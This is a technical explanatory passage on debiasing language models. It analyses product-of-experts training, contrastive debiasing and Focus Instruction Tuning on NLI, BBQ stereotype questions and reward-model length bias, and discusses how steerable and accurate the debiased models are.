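Product training made BERT's answers less dependent on overlap, but it also made overlap easier to detect in the model's representation. For overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, 1.9 for the pretrained model and 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI. Product training with overlap features raised it to 4.0, and the probe's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.7%. For subsequences, compression rose from 3.2 to 4.2.

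The evidence is weaker for other biases. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to 3.00 when the product used a claim-only model, which is within the variation between runs. On SNLI, the product also raised compression for overlap and subsequences by amounts that were small compared with the variation between runs.

Across debiasing methods, Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between robustness and compression in six of seven comparisons. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.76, but each covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. In a more direct test that varied the strength of debiasing within one method, the focal loss, stronger debiasing made overlap and subsequences easier to detect. The models' representations of nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, changed much less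 on average.

This pattern makes some sense, because product training changes how the predicted label depends on the bias feature, but its loss doesn't penalise the model for representing that feature. A model needs to represent negation, since "not" affects what a sentence means. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the extra information isn't necessarily harmful. A main model that learns to handle overlapping pairs differently, or to compensate for the bias-only model's mistakes, may also need to detect the feature more reliably than one that follows the shortcut.

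### Encoding a feature and using it

A probe measures what the representation contains, which can differ from what the answer depends on. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one recording whether the hypothesis contains "not" and the other whether the sentences contradict each other. If the output layer gives the first number a weight of zero, a probe can still detect "not" perfectly, but changing that number would never change the answer. Ravichander and colleagues raise this limitation, so they measured how cues affected predictions.

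To steer a model with an instruction to use negation, the model must encode that negation is present, and the instruction must be able to make the answer depend on that information. The probing results suggest that product training usually preserves the information. But the training examples contain no such instructions, so the loss does not train the main model to change how it uses negation in response to them.

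Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, treat the remaining information as a fault and try to reduce it. They repeated the probing experiments and also found that product-of-experts training made overlap on MNLI easier to detect. Their alternative, debiasing contrastive learning, changes the representation directly by moving some examples' vectors closer together and others further apart.

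The method trains TinyBERT as a biased model and collects the training examples that it misclassifies with at least 0.6 probability on its chosen label. "I don't love cats" would be a typical case. For each training example, the method selects collected examples with the same label but very different representations, and pulls their vectors towards that of the training example. It also finds the example with a different label that the biased model represents most similarly, and pushes its vector away. A neutral pair containing "not" would therefore move towards neutral pairs without "not" and away from a contradiction that contains it. The total loss weights this contrastive part at 0.1 and the ordinary loss at 0.9.

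The table compares the results with ordinary BERT and with a product of experts that used the same TinyBERT. The first six columns give accuracy in percent. Scramble is a set of SNLI-style pairs with changed word order. The last column gives compression for negative words on MNLI.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | Compression, negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
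| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 | 90.6 | 72.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 2.44 |
| Product | 81.6 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 62.2 | 2.47 |
| Contrastive | 84.2 | 68.3 | 90.6 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 63.3 | 1.88 |

The contrastive method avoided the product's drop in accuracy on ordinary data, which reached almost 7 points on SNLI. Its advantage over the product on HANS and FEVER Symmetric was only about a point, within the variation between runs. When Lyu and colleagues removed the two rules for choosing examples and kept a standard contrastive loss, HANS accuracy fell to 63.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the biased model to select which examples to pull together and push apart.

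The method reduced the model's internal information about negation but did not eliminate it. On MNLI, the probe still detected negative words 80.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% after ordinary training and 86.7% after product training. This reduction is an improvement over product training for a developer who only wants robustness, but it could make it harder to get the model to use negation when a user asks for it.

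## Adapting the method to autoregressive language models

For each input, a BERT classifier produces one distribution over a few labels. An autoregressive language model produces a distribution over its whole vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more, and does so again for every token it writes. The probability of a text s with L tokens is

P(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})

A hypothesis-only classifier gives three probabilities, one for each NLI label, so a developer can't multiply them directly with a distribution over 100,000 tokens. The developer has to either reduce the language model's output to the size of the label set or expand the bias-only model's output to cover the vocabulary. Lamb and colleagues reduced the language model's output when they compared product-of-experts debiasing with their own method on BBQ.

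### Reducing the output to one token

Their version works on multiple-choice questions where a single token, such as A, B or C, stands for each answer:

1. The language model reads the question with its options and computes a logit for every token that could come next.
2. The developer keeps only the logits of the three option tokens and applies softmax to them, which gives a distribution p over the options.
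3. The bias model gives its own distribution b over the same options.
4. The developer multiplies the two and rescales the result to get the combined prediction q.
5. The loss is −log q for the correct option, and training uses it to update the language model.

From the second step on, the language model is a three-label classifier, so the earlier analysis of the gradient applies unchanged.

This example uses the book club question from BBQ with the longer context, which shows that the 22-year-old is the forgetful one. The logits and the bias model's probabilities below are invented.

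| Option | Logit | p | b | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 78-year-old (stereotype) | 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| B: the 22-year-old (correct) | 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| C: not known | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The language model gives the stereotype answer, A, a slightly higher probability than the correct answer, B. Ordinary training on these three options would push the logit for B up by 1 − 0.331 = 0.669, while training with the product would push it up by 0.931. The downward push on A grows from 0.547 to 0.906. If the context had described the 78-year-old forgetting names, A would be correct, and the upward push on it would shrink from 0.453 to 0.094.

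This loss does not depend on the logits of tokens outside the three options. Suppose the token "The" has a logit of 4.0 at the same position because the model tends to answer in sentences. If the remaining tokens have negligible probability, "The" gets 80% of the probability and the three letters share the other 20%. The loss would be the same if the letters shared 99% in the same proportions. Training can therefore teach the model which letter to prefer without teaching it to begin its answer with a letter.

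### Training the bias model on stereotypes

Lamb and colleagues adapt the method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, but train the bias model on stereotype labels instead of correct ones. They describe its input as the biased feature of the example, but don't specify what that includes for a BBQ question. A natural choice would be the question and answer options without the context, since the question and options are enough to determine the stereotype label.

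This changes what b means. Xiong and colleagues' derivation requires b to match how often each label is correct given the bias features. Neither paper analyzes how stereotype labels affect that condition, so what follows is an inference from the design of BBQ.

In half of BBQ's questions, the context doesn't settle the answer, and "unknown" is correct. Parrish and colleagues balanced the other half so that the correct person fits the stereotype half the time. The stereotype answer is therefore correct for 25% of all questions, the other person for 25% and "unknown" for 50%. Consistent with this, a Mistral model that Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned on the correct answers was at least 98% accurate, and its answers matched the stereotype label on about 25% of the questions.

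A bias-only model trained in the original way would learn these frequencies and give the two people equal probability, so the product would do nothing specific to discourage the stereotype. BBQ's training questions don't reward the stereotype the way MNLI rewards "not". If a language model favours the 78-year-old, it probably learned this from earlier training text. Training the bias-only model on stereotype labels puts the association into b, which training on the correct labels can't do.

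The drawback is that b no longer matches the true frequencies. Suppose the bias model has learned its task well and gives the stereotype answer a probability of 98% and each of the others 1%. The best main model is still proportional to P(y | x) / b, so a main model that could use only the groups and the question would settle at about 0.3% for the stereotype answer, 33% for the other person and 66% for "unknown". It would learn to avoid the stereotype answer, although that answer is right a quarter of the time.

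The main model also reads the context, which limits the damage. If the context makes the answer certain, P(y | x) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, and dividing by b changes nothing. BBQ comes close to this, since crowd workers' majority votes matched the intended answer on 99.7% of a sample of 300 questions. This may be why the debiased model in Lamb and colleagues' comparison still answered accurately.

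Less certain evidence would be riskier. If the full input supports the stereotype answer with 95% probability, the other person with 4% and "unknown" with 1%, dividing by the same b leaves the stereotype answer with 16% and gives the other person 67%. A debiased model would then name the wrong person because the evidence happened to agree with a stereotype. In Xiong and colleagues' theory, calibration errors are also most likely to do harm in cases like this.

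Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, would not help here. It fits the bias model's confidence to the correct labels, and the stereotype answer is correct less often than a random guess among three options. The best temperature would therefore flatten b towards one third for each option, which would reduce the method to ordinary training. A bias weight below 1 would be a compromise. At a weight of 0.3, the 98% falls to about 66%.

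Parrish and colleagues' bias score can help show whether a model has overcorrected in this way, which overall accuracy can't. For questions that the context settles, the score excludes "unknown" answers and is twice the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype, minus 1. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that leans against stereotypes scores below 0.

### What a single token leaves out

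The reduction works when the answers differ at their first token. If the model has to write "The 22-year-old" or "The 78-year-old", both answers begin with "The", so a product at the first position can't make one more likely than the other. Lamb and colleagues use written-out labels on their other datasets, so the method was easier to apply to BBQ.

Their evaluation also hides the effect of leaving out probability outside the options. They use constrained decoding, which forces one of the answer labels to appear in the output, and stop the model after five new tokens. A response counts as correct if it contains the target label. This is a reasonable way to measure which option a model prefers, but a model that would normally start its answer with "The" could score well and still behave differently in ordinary use.

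Free text has no list of options to renormalise over. Lamb and colleagues built a version of BBQ without answer options. The model writes its own answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judges whether it means the same as the target. They tested their own method on this version, but not product-of-experts training.

If the model reasons before it answers, the first new token begins the reasoning, so the developer would have to move the product to the position where the final answer appears. The model may have already written "older people tend to forget names" by then, so that the answer token only repeats a conclusion. If the training data include the reasoning and the developer applies the ordinary loss to it, training can reinforce a stereotype in the reasoning while the product discourages it a few tokens later.

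### Two products for an answer of any length

Extractive question answering, the task in SQuAD, avoids some of these limits because the model only has to choose where in the passage the answer starts and ends. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), a study of position bias, forms one product for the start and another for the end, then adds the two losses. These two products are enough for an answer of any length.

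The shortcut they studied is to always look for the answer on the same side of a passage word that also occurs in the question. They kept only the 33,256 SQuAD training questions where the shared word nearest the answer comes before it. BERT trained on these did much worse on questions where that word comes after the answer.

The experiments used two bias-only models. One is a fixed rule that gives equal probability to every word in a particular position relative to a word shared by the question and the passage. The other is a BERT-base model that receives only a 1 or a 0 for each passage word, showing whether the question contains it. Both must give every passage word a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. The rule takes almost no compute. The BERT-base model is as large as the main model, but a developer can freeze it and compute its predictions once.

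The table gives F1 scores after training on the filtered questions, except in the first row, which shows BERT trained on all of SQuAD for comparison. The first column of scores covers answers directly after a shared word, as in much of the training data. The second covers answers directly before a shared word, and the third covers answers three or more words before one.

| Training | Directly after | Directly before | Three or more words before |
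|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all of SQuAD | 90.3 | 92.5 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 88.4 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| Product, fixed rule | 85.6 | 25.2 | 59.1 |
| Product, position-only BERT | 83.2 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Learned mixture, fixed rule | 89.0 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| Learned mixture, position-only BERT | 86.3 | 82.7 | 75.9 |

With a position-only BERT as the bias-only model, the product of experts recovered about half of the performance lost to filtering on answers directly before a shared word, but lost 5 points on the kind of answer it had trained on. The learned mixture, which uses a separate bias weight for each example, did better on both kinds of answer.

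The 25.2 probably comes from a mistake, because the rule as printed favours words directly before a shared word, while the answers in this training set come after one. With the opposite filter, F1 fell instead on answers directly after a shared word, from 74.1 to 29.1. If the two directions were swapped, the experiment also illustrates the risk with stereotype labels. In both cases the bias-only model strongly favours answers that are often wrong in the training data, so the main model can reduce the loss by learning to avoid them.

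### A product at every token

A language model that writes its own answer can't rely on two positions. The direct generalisation is to form a product over the full vocabulary at every step t:

q_t(v) ∝ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) · b(v | x_B, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here v is a possible next token, x_B stands for the bias features, and y₁ to y_{t−1} are the answer tokens so far. The loss sums −log q_t for the correct token at each step.

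The bias-only model must now be a language model with the same vocabulary as the main model. It also needs the earlier answer tokens to predict grammatical continuations, but with those tokens it learns ordinary language as well as the bias. Suppose that after "22-year-", both models correctly give "old" a probability of 90% and one other token 10%. Their product gives "old" almost 99%, which is too high, so on average training lowers the main model's own probability for "old". At the optimum, the main model would give each token 50%, because the bias-only model already supplies the correct probabilities. Once the developer discarded the bias-only model, sampling from the main model would produce "old" only half the time.

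The earlier tokens also reveal the answer. Once the correct answer has begun "The 22", even a bias model without access to the context can identify who was forgetful. The model chooses between the two answers only at the token where they diverge, so most of the useful debiasing happens there. A developer could apply the product only at that token and use the ordinary loss elsewhere, but would have to find that token in each example, which is hard when a correct answer can take many forms.

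A full product also takes a lot of compute or storage, because developers have to run a second language model over every training token or store its predictions beforehand. A 200-token answer with a vocabulary of 100,000 requires 20 million probabilities per example, compared with three for a BBQ question. The fluency problem is smaller if both models stay in use, as in language models that learn the residual of an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it.

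### A product inside the reward model

Another option is to debias the model that scores the language model's output, rather than the output itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score highly. The reward model gives one score to a whole response, so the response can be any length and include reasoning.

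Reward models have a well-known shortcut of their own, which is to prefer longer responses. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce it. An ordinary reward model r predicts that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). Since this is a two-label classifier, multiplying two such predictions and rescaling amounts to adding the differences in reward:

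q = σ((r₁ − r₂) + (s₁ − s₂))

where s is the bias-only model's reward. Suppose that the longer response leads by 1.5 according to the bias-only model and by 0.5 according to the main one. If people preferred the longer response, the combined prediction is 88% correct and the push on the main model's difference is 0.12, compared with 0.38 in ordinary training. If they preferred the shorter one, the push is 0.88 instead of 0.62. Shen and colleagues print a somewhat different formula, which multiplies the rewards themselves and applies softmax before comparing the responses, but the aim is the same.

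Their main reward model had 7 billion parameters and their bias-only model had 560 million. They added random noise to the smaller model's token vectors to obscure the meaning of the text and trained it with a higher learning rate, expecting it to pick up simple patterns such as length without being given the length as an input. They trained both models together and discarded the smaller one before training the language model, so the method adds computation only during reward training.

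The method reduced the length bias without removing it. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. On the main dataset, a language model based on Alpaca gave responses that were on average 15% shorter than after training with an ordinary reward model, but the reductions for the LLaMA and BLOOMZ versions were only 4% and 1%. Human annotators gave the debiased Alpaca model a win rate of 57% against the ordinary one, counting ties as half a win, though Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples. A separate reward model based on GPT-J gave the ordinary model a slightly higher average score (0.241 against 0.221), but it may also be biased towards length.

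The bias-only model learned to reward length. When Shen and colleagues trained the Alpaca model with it alone, responses were almost as long as with the ordinary reward model. But it probably learned more than length. Its accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and was within a point of the main model's at every size. Length is easy to measure, so a larger model shouldn't gain ten points from it. The larger bias-only models were probably also judging what the responses said, and training with the product then makes the main reward model less likely to learn some of the preferences it is supposed to capture.

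## Testing whether instructions can steer the debiased model

A language model takes instructions in its prompt, so a user can ask a debiased model to use the bias feature again. Lamb and colleagues tested whether a model trained with a product of experts (PoE) follows such an instruction. They compared it with their own method, Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), which trains a language model to change its answer according to the feature named in the prompt.

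### How Focus Instruction Tuning works

FIT is ordinary fine-tuning with one addition to the prompt, the focus instruction. It comes in four kinds:

- an empty instruction, which leaves the usual task prompt unchanged (the default prompt)
- an instruction to focus on one feature
- an instruction to ignore one feature
- an instruction to focus on one feature and ignore another

The instruction also determines the target answer, which the method calls the focus label. If y is the correct label and yₛ is the label that the bias feature suggests, then:

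- the target is y if the instruction is empty, says to use the core feature, or only says to ignore a bias feature
- the target is yₛ if the instruction says to use the bias feature

The conference slides by Lamb and colleagues give an example based on BBQ. An old man in a park is trying, without much success, to help a much younger man remember details about a party, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. If the instruction is to ignore age, the target answer is the younger man. If it is to focus on age, the target answer is the old man. The story and question are the same in both cases, so the model can only tell which answer to give from the instruction.

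Training minimises the average of

−log p(y_focus | i, x)

over the training examples x and randomly drawn focus instructions i. The default prompt gets a small share of the draws, and the other instructions split the rest equally. Suppose that half of the draws for the park question call for each man. A model that disregards the instruction can do no better than give each answer 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero.

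Because FIT uses the ordinary language-model loss, it works for answers of any length and needs no second model. However, the developer must know which label the bias feature predicts for each training example. The PoE model in the comparison required the same information, because its bias model was trained on BBQ's stereotype labels.

In the datasets they built themselves, Lamb and colleagues also made sure the bias feature didn't predict the correct label during training. With three labels, the label it suggested was correct a third of the time. This makes the instructions easier to learn. If the bias feature suggested the correct label on 90% of examples, both kinds of instruction would have the same target on those examples, and the model could learn to tell them apart only from the other 10%. But developers use PoE training when the bias feature does predict the label in the training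 data.

### The BBQ experiment

For BBQ, the core feature is the question's context, and the nine bias features include gender identity and race or ethnicity. FIT's training data included six of them. The other three appeared only in the test, to check whether a model could follow instructions about a feature it hadn't seen in training.

Lamb and colleagues ran their main experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters. All three had already been trained to follow instructions in general. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original parameters fixed, and ran each experiment four times.

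The experiment tested each model with six prompts. The correct answer is the target for four of them: the default prompt, an instruction to use the context, an instruction to ignore the social group, and an instruction to do both. The stereotype label is the target for the other two: an instruction to use the social group, and an instruction to use the social group and ignore the context. Focus accuracy is the share of answers that match the target, calculated separately for each prompt.

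Lamb and colleagues compare PoE with FIT in an appendix and describe the comparison as an additional experiment, since FIT's main purpose is steering. The PoE models under the default prompt gave the correct answer about as often as the FIT models instructed to use the context. When instructed to use the social group, the PoE models had low focus accuracy. Lamb and colleagues report that these models defaulted to the correct answer under every prompt.

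Lamb and colleagues show the PoE scores only in a chart, and their slides and project page don't list the values either, so the gap between PoE and FIT is known only roughly. The comparison also uses a different prompt for each method, but this hardly matters, because FIT's accuracy differs by at most 0.4 points between the two prompts.

The table shows the exact focus accuracy (%) of the other methods for the six bias features in FIT's training data. Each model has two columns, the first for the default prompt and the second for the prompt with the instruction to use the social group.

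| Method | Mistral, default | Mistral, use group | Llama, default | Llama, use group | Vicuna, default | Vicuna, use group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.2 | 33.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 37.1 |
| Four examples in the prompt | 77.5 | 40.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 99.9 | 24.8 | 99.8 | 24.8 | 97.5 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on focus labels, without instructions | 85.8 | 39.6 | 83.6 | 40.3 | 79.6 | 44.4 |
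| FIT | 99.8 | 94.1 | 99.3 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 |

The third row is the most useful check on the PoE result. These models were trained on correct answers with the ordinary loss and no bias model. When prompted to use the social group, they had a focus accuracy of about 25%.

### Why a correct model scores 25%

When the prompt says to use the social group, a model that always gives the correct answer y scores only when y equals yₛ. By design, the stereotype is correct for 25% of BBQ's questions, so the model's focus accuracy is 25%.

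The same reasoning gives a range for a model that makes some mistakes. A wrong answer can move the score by at most one question in either direction, so

|focus accuracy − share of questions where y = yₛ| ≤ error rate

where the error rate is the share of wrong answers under the same prompt. If a PoE model is 98% accurate whatever the prompt says, its focus accuracy has to be between 23% and 27% when the prompt says to use the social group. This is a calculation, not a reported result, but it shows what "low" should mean here if Lamb and colleagues' description of the PoE models is right.

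A score of 25% is lower than the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. However, "unknown" is correct for half of the questions and is never the stereotype label, so the low score doesn't mean that the model resists the instruction.

A score near 25% also doesn't prove that the model kept answering correctly. It could change many answers in response to the instruction and still match the stereotype on a quarter of the questions by coincidence. To rule this out, one could score the same answers against the correct labels, or use several test sets in which the bias feature is correct at different rates.

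### A check with varying bias

Lamb and colleagues have test sets of the second kind for SMNLI, a dataset they built by selecting examples from MNLI. Its bias feature is the genre of the text. Each genre is paired with one label: contradiction for government documents, neutral for fiction and entailment for travel writing. That label is correct for a third of the examples in the training data and in one test set, 90% in a second test set and 10% in another. In a fourth, each genre is paired with a different label 90% of the time, so the original label is correct for about 5% of the examples.

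When told to use the genre, a model that ignores the instruction should score high on the second set and low on the last two. If it labels 89% of examples correctly under every prompt and divides its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels, it should match the genre's label on about 33%, 81%, 14% and 10% of the examples in the four sets. These scores average 34%, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

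The Mistral model fine-tuned on correct answers averaged 33.4%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points across the four sets. Llama and Vicuna were similar, at 35.2% and 33.7%, with standard deviations of 27.8 and 28.8 points. These results match what a model that ignores the instruction would produce. FIT's Mistral model averaged 96.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so it followed the instruction equally well regardless of how often the genre's label was correct.

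The SMNLI experiments don't include a PoE model, so the claim that PoE models always default to the correct answer rests on BBQ, where the stereotype label is correct at only one rate.

### What makes a model steerable

Plain fine-tuning is just as unsteerable on BBQ, so multiplying the predictions can't be the only cause of PoE's low score. Both methods train the model only to give the correct answer, not to change its answer when instructed.

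The gradient of the product-of-experts loss with respect to the main model's logit for each label is the combined prediction minus the correct answer. If a developer added focus instructions to the training prompts but kept the correct label as the target, neither the correct answer nor the bias model's prediction would depend on the instruction. The main model's best prediction would be the same under every instruction, so training would teach it to ignore the instruction.

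If the training prompts contain no focus instructions, the loss doesn't determine how the model responds to them later. A model that already followed such instructions could in principle keep doing so, but these models weren't very good at it even before fine-tuning. Mistral matched the stereotype label on 33.8% of the questions when instructed to use the social group, and on 30.2% when also instructed to ignore the context. Llama reached 53.3%, but it also made many mistakes under the default prompt, so some of those matches may have been ordinary stereotyping rather than a response to the instruction. No model exceeded 51% when the prompt also included four worked examples with the same instruction.

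The models in the fourth row of the BBQ table were trained on the same questions and focus labels as FIT, including stereotype labels, but their training prompts left out the instructions. They got many more questions wrong under the default prompt and reached only 40% to 44% when the prompt said to use the social group. Training on stereotype answers alone therefore doesn't explain FIT's success.

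These scores are about what a model would get if it gave the same answers under both prompts. Mistral answered 14.2% of the questions wrongly under the default prompt. If all of those wrong answers were stereotype labels, they would add 14.2 points to the 25% of questions where the stereotype is correct, for a total of 39.2%, close to the reported 39.6%. The same calculation gives 41.4% for Llama and 45.4% for Vicuna, whose reported scores are 40.3% and 44.4%. Learning to give stereotype answers made these models more biased without making them easier to steer. For a model to learn to be steered, its training target has to vary with an instruction it can see.

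A second cause is specific to PoE. Removing the bias model leaves the finished model without a separate factor whose weight a developer could change.

The experiment can't show whether PoE training makes a model less steerable than plain fine-tuning does. With plain fine-tuning, the model already scores as if it didn't respond to the instruction at all, so PoE could hardly do worse. Testing this would require a setting where the model still responds partly to focus instructions after plain fine-tuning.

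### How far FIT's control extends

FIT's score of 94% to 97% includes questions where the stereotype label is also correct, so following the instruction and ignoring it lead to the same answer. Even if Mistral with FIT got all of those right, it would have to give the stereotype label on 92% of the remaining questions to reach 94.1%. The high score therefore does reflect the instruction's influence.

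For the three bias features left out of training, FIT's focus accuracy was 83% to 85% when it was prompted to use them. By the same calculation, it gave the stereotype label on at least 77% of the questions where that label was wrong. The model had already learned many stereotypes from its earlier training text, so it only had to learn that an instruction to use a social group means answering with the stereotype.

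The SMNLI results support this explanation. Lamb and colleagues tested FIT on three new genres, including face-to-face conversation, and assigned a label to each. A model couldn't infer from general knowledge that face-to-face conversation goes with contradiction, and focus accuracy was low with instructions to use the new genres. It stayed above 80% with instructions to use the core feature or ignore the genre. The models still changed their predictions when the instruction changed, which Lamb and colleagues count as steerability, but a user couldn't rely on getting the intended answer.

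FIT also works less well when features overlap. Lamb and colleagues trained Llama on examples from HANS with instructions about two of its shortcuts, then tested it on a third, the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken sequence of words in it. Focus accuracy was lower for this shortcut than for the two used in training. One reason may be that a single pair can fit all three. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" contains every word of "The actor slept", in sequence and as a complete clause. An instruction to use one shortcut and ignore another is hard to follow when both apply to the same words.

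Focus accuracy on SMNLI hardly changed when Lamb and colleagues replaced the training instructions with paraphrases written by ChatGPT. FIT also worked on BBQ with Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, generally better with the larger ones.

### An unequal comparison

FIT's advantage on this test is expected, because FIT was trained on the behaviour that the test measures and PoE wasn't. Many of FIT's training prompts named a social group and had a stereotype label as the target, while PoE's target was always the correct answer. The experiment shows that PoE doesn't produce steerability as a side effect, but it doesn't show that a product of experts would remain unsteerable if its training included focus instructions and focus labels.

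The other half of the result, that FIT debiases as well as PoE, is weaker than it looks because almost any reasonable training method would look equally good here. Under the default prompt, plain fine-tuning already gets 97.5% to 99.9% of the questions right for the six features in training and 98.2% to 99.1% for the other three, so a debiasing method can gain at most 2.5 points. Scores for the fine-tuned models can vary by about that much between runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.2 points for plain fine-tuning and 4.1 for FIT.

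Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself. Mistral's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 99.9% after fine-tuning on correct answers, and Llama's rose from 53.4% to 99.8%. Stereotypes don't help a model answer BBQ's training questions, so a model that learns to answer them correctly has to stop relying on stereotypes, with or without a bias model. PoE's contribution should be largest when the shortcut does help on the training data, as negation does in MNLI, but the appendix doesn't include an experiment on that case.

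A more informative comparison would train all three methods on data where the bias feature usually predicts the label, then test them on data where it doesn't. Plain fine-tuning should then do poorly, leaving room for PoE to improve on it. The comparison would also be harder for FIT, because the bias feature would usually suggest the correct label in training, so the instructions would make a difference on fewer examples.

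### Whether control costs accuracy

On BBQ, making the model steerable reduced its accuracy very little, even though it had to learn two ways of answering and when to use each. Under the default prompt, on the six features used in training, FIT scored 0.1 points below plain fine-tuning for Mistral and 0.5 below for Llama, but 0.8 above for Vicuna. On the three held-out features, FIT scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower.

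The next table compares the two methods on SMNLI and on a sentiment dataset called SS. To make SS, Lamb and colleagues had a language model insert the word "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into film reviews. "Pineapple" suggests a negative label and "Bayesian" a positive one. Scores are focus accuracy (%), averaged over each dataset's four test sets.

| Dataset | Model | Plain fine-tuning, default | FIT, default | Plain fine-tuning, use bias feature | FIT, use bias feature |
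|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMNLI | Mistral | 89.0 | 87.8 | 33.4 | 96.3 |
| SMNLI | Llama | 88.0 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 92.9 |
| SMNLI | Vicuna | 89.2 | 80.3 | 33.7 | 89.4 |
| SS | Mistral | 95.1 | 95.3 | 44.5 | 99.9 |
| SS | Llama | 95.2 | 94.9 | 44.5 | 99.8 |
| SS | Vicuna | 95.5 | 95.0 | 44.6 | 99.9 |

On SS, FIT scored within half a point of plain fine-tuning. On SMNLI, it scored about a point lower for Mistral and Llama, but almost nine points lower for Vicuna. Vicuna's gap widened to 11 points with a prompt to ignore the genre.

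Vicuna seems to have become worse at inference in general, perhaps because fewer of its training examples taught the core task. Its nine-point loss is unlikely to come from using the genre shortcut when nobody had asked it to, because its accuracy varies too little between test sets. To lose nine points this way, Vicuna would have to use the genre on about 16% of examples. Its accuracy would then be much higher on the set where the genre's label is correct 90% of the time than on the others, with a standard deviation of about 5 points across the four sets. The reported standard deviation is 0.4 points. Lamb and colleagues don't explain the drop, and with only three models it is hard to know how common it would be.

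They also checked whether FIT had damaged abilities unrelated to the task. After FIT on SMNLI, GPT-4o rated the models' responses to 500 general instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.51 to 3.45 for Llama, stayed at 3.65 for Mistral and rose from 3.46 to 3.50 for Vicuna, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6% for Llama and from 29.4% to 29.0% for Mistral. The MMLU result is weak evidence because guessing among the four options gives 25%, and both models started so close to that level that a serious loss of knowledge would barely lower their scores.

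In these experiments, the accuracy loss from making a model steerable was close to zero in most cases and substantial in one, which doesn't support the idea that steerability requires giving up accuracy. The results also don't suggest that PoE gains accuracy by giving up control, since plain fine-tuning is just as hard to steer and the BBQ results don't show PoE outperforming it.

### When a fixed answer is better

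In some applications, users shouldn't be able to bring a bias back. In another example from the slides, a woman and a man interview an engineering candidate. The woman asks about algorithms and the man asks about behaviour, and the model has to say which of them wasn't able to ask technical questions. The correct answer is the man. A FIT model should answer "the woman" if the prompt says to focus on gender, because it has been rewarded for doing so. An employer using a language model to summarise interviews would have good reason to prefer one that answers "the man" whatever the prompt says about gender.

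Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use FIT to make a model biased, but they point out that people can already do this by fine-tuning a model on biased data. However, fine-tuning requires a set of biased examples and access to the model's parameters or a training service, while anyone who can write a FIT model's prompt needs only one sentence.

But PoE's rigidity doesn't guarantee security. The test used straightforward focus instructions, not deliberate attempts to get around the training, such as a long role-play or a false claim about the people in the question. Someone with access to the model's parameters could also retrain it to use the bias. On BBQ, plain fine-tuning is equally rigid, so a developer with similar training data wouldn't need PoE to get a fixed answer.

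A fixed answer also makes the developer's mistakes harder to correct. If the bias model learned some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut, as hypothesis-only models do, users can't restore the influence of that evidence by asking the main model to rely more on the hypothesis.

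## Ways to keep control at inference

The most direct way to keep control is to keep the bias-only model. Other methods put the control in places such as the main model's activations or the training prompt.

### A bias weight chosen after training

Suppose the developer stores both models and computes each answer as

answer ∝ p · b^β

where β is a bias weight that the developer can change for every question. It has the same form as a training-time weight, but it acts on the finished prediction, so changing it requires no retraining. Lamb and colleagues didn't test this with their PoE models, so what follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

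Take the earlier entailment pair with "not" in the hypothesis, where p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8):

| β | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

A weight of 0 gives the usual debiased model. After training with the plain product, a weight of 1 gives the combined prediction that training optimised. It should therefore be the most accurate setting on data where "not" predicts contradiction as well as it did in the training data. The answer changes from entailment to contradiction at the weight β where 0.7 · 0.1^β = 0.1 · 0.8^β, which simplifies to 8^β = 7, so β is about 0.94.

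The weight β needed to switch the answer differs for each example. If the main model gave entailment 98% and contradiction 0.5%, switching the answer to contradiction would take a weight of about 2.5. To make every answer follow the cue, the developer would need a very large β, which in effect replaces the main model with the bias-only model. On BBQ, this would raise the PoE model's focus accuracy from about 25% to the share of stereotype labels that the bias-only model predicts correctly.

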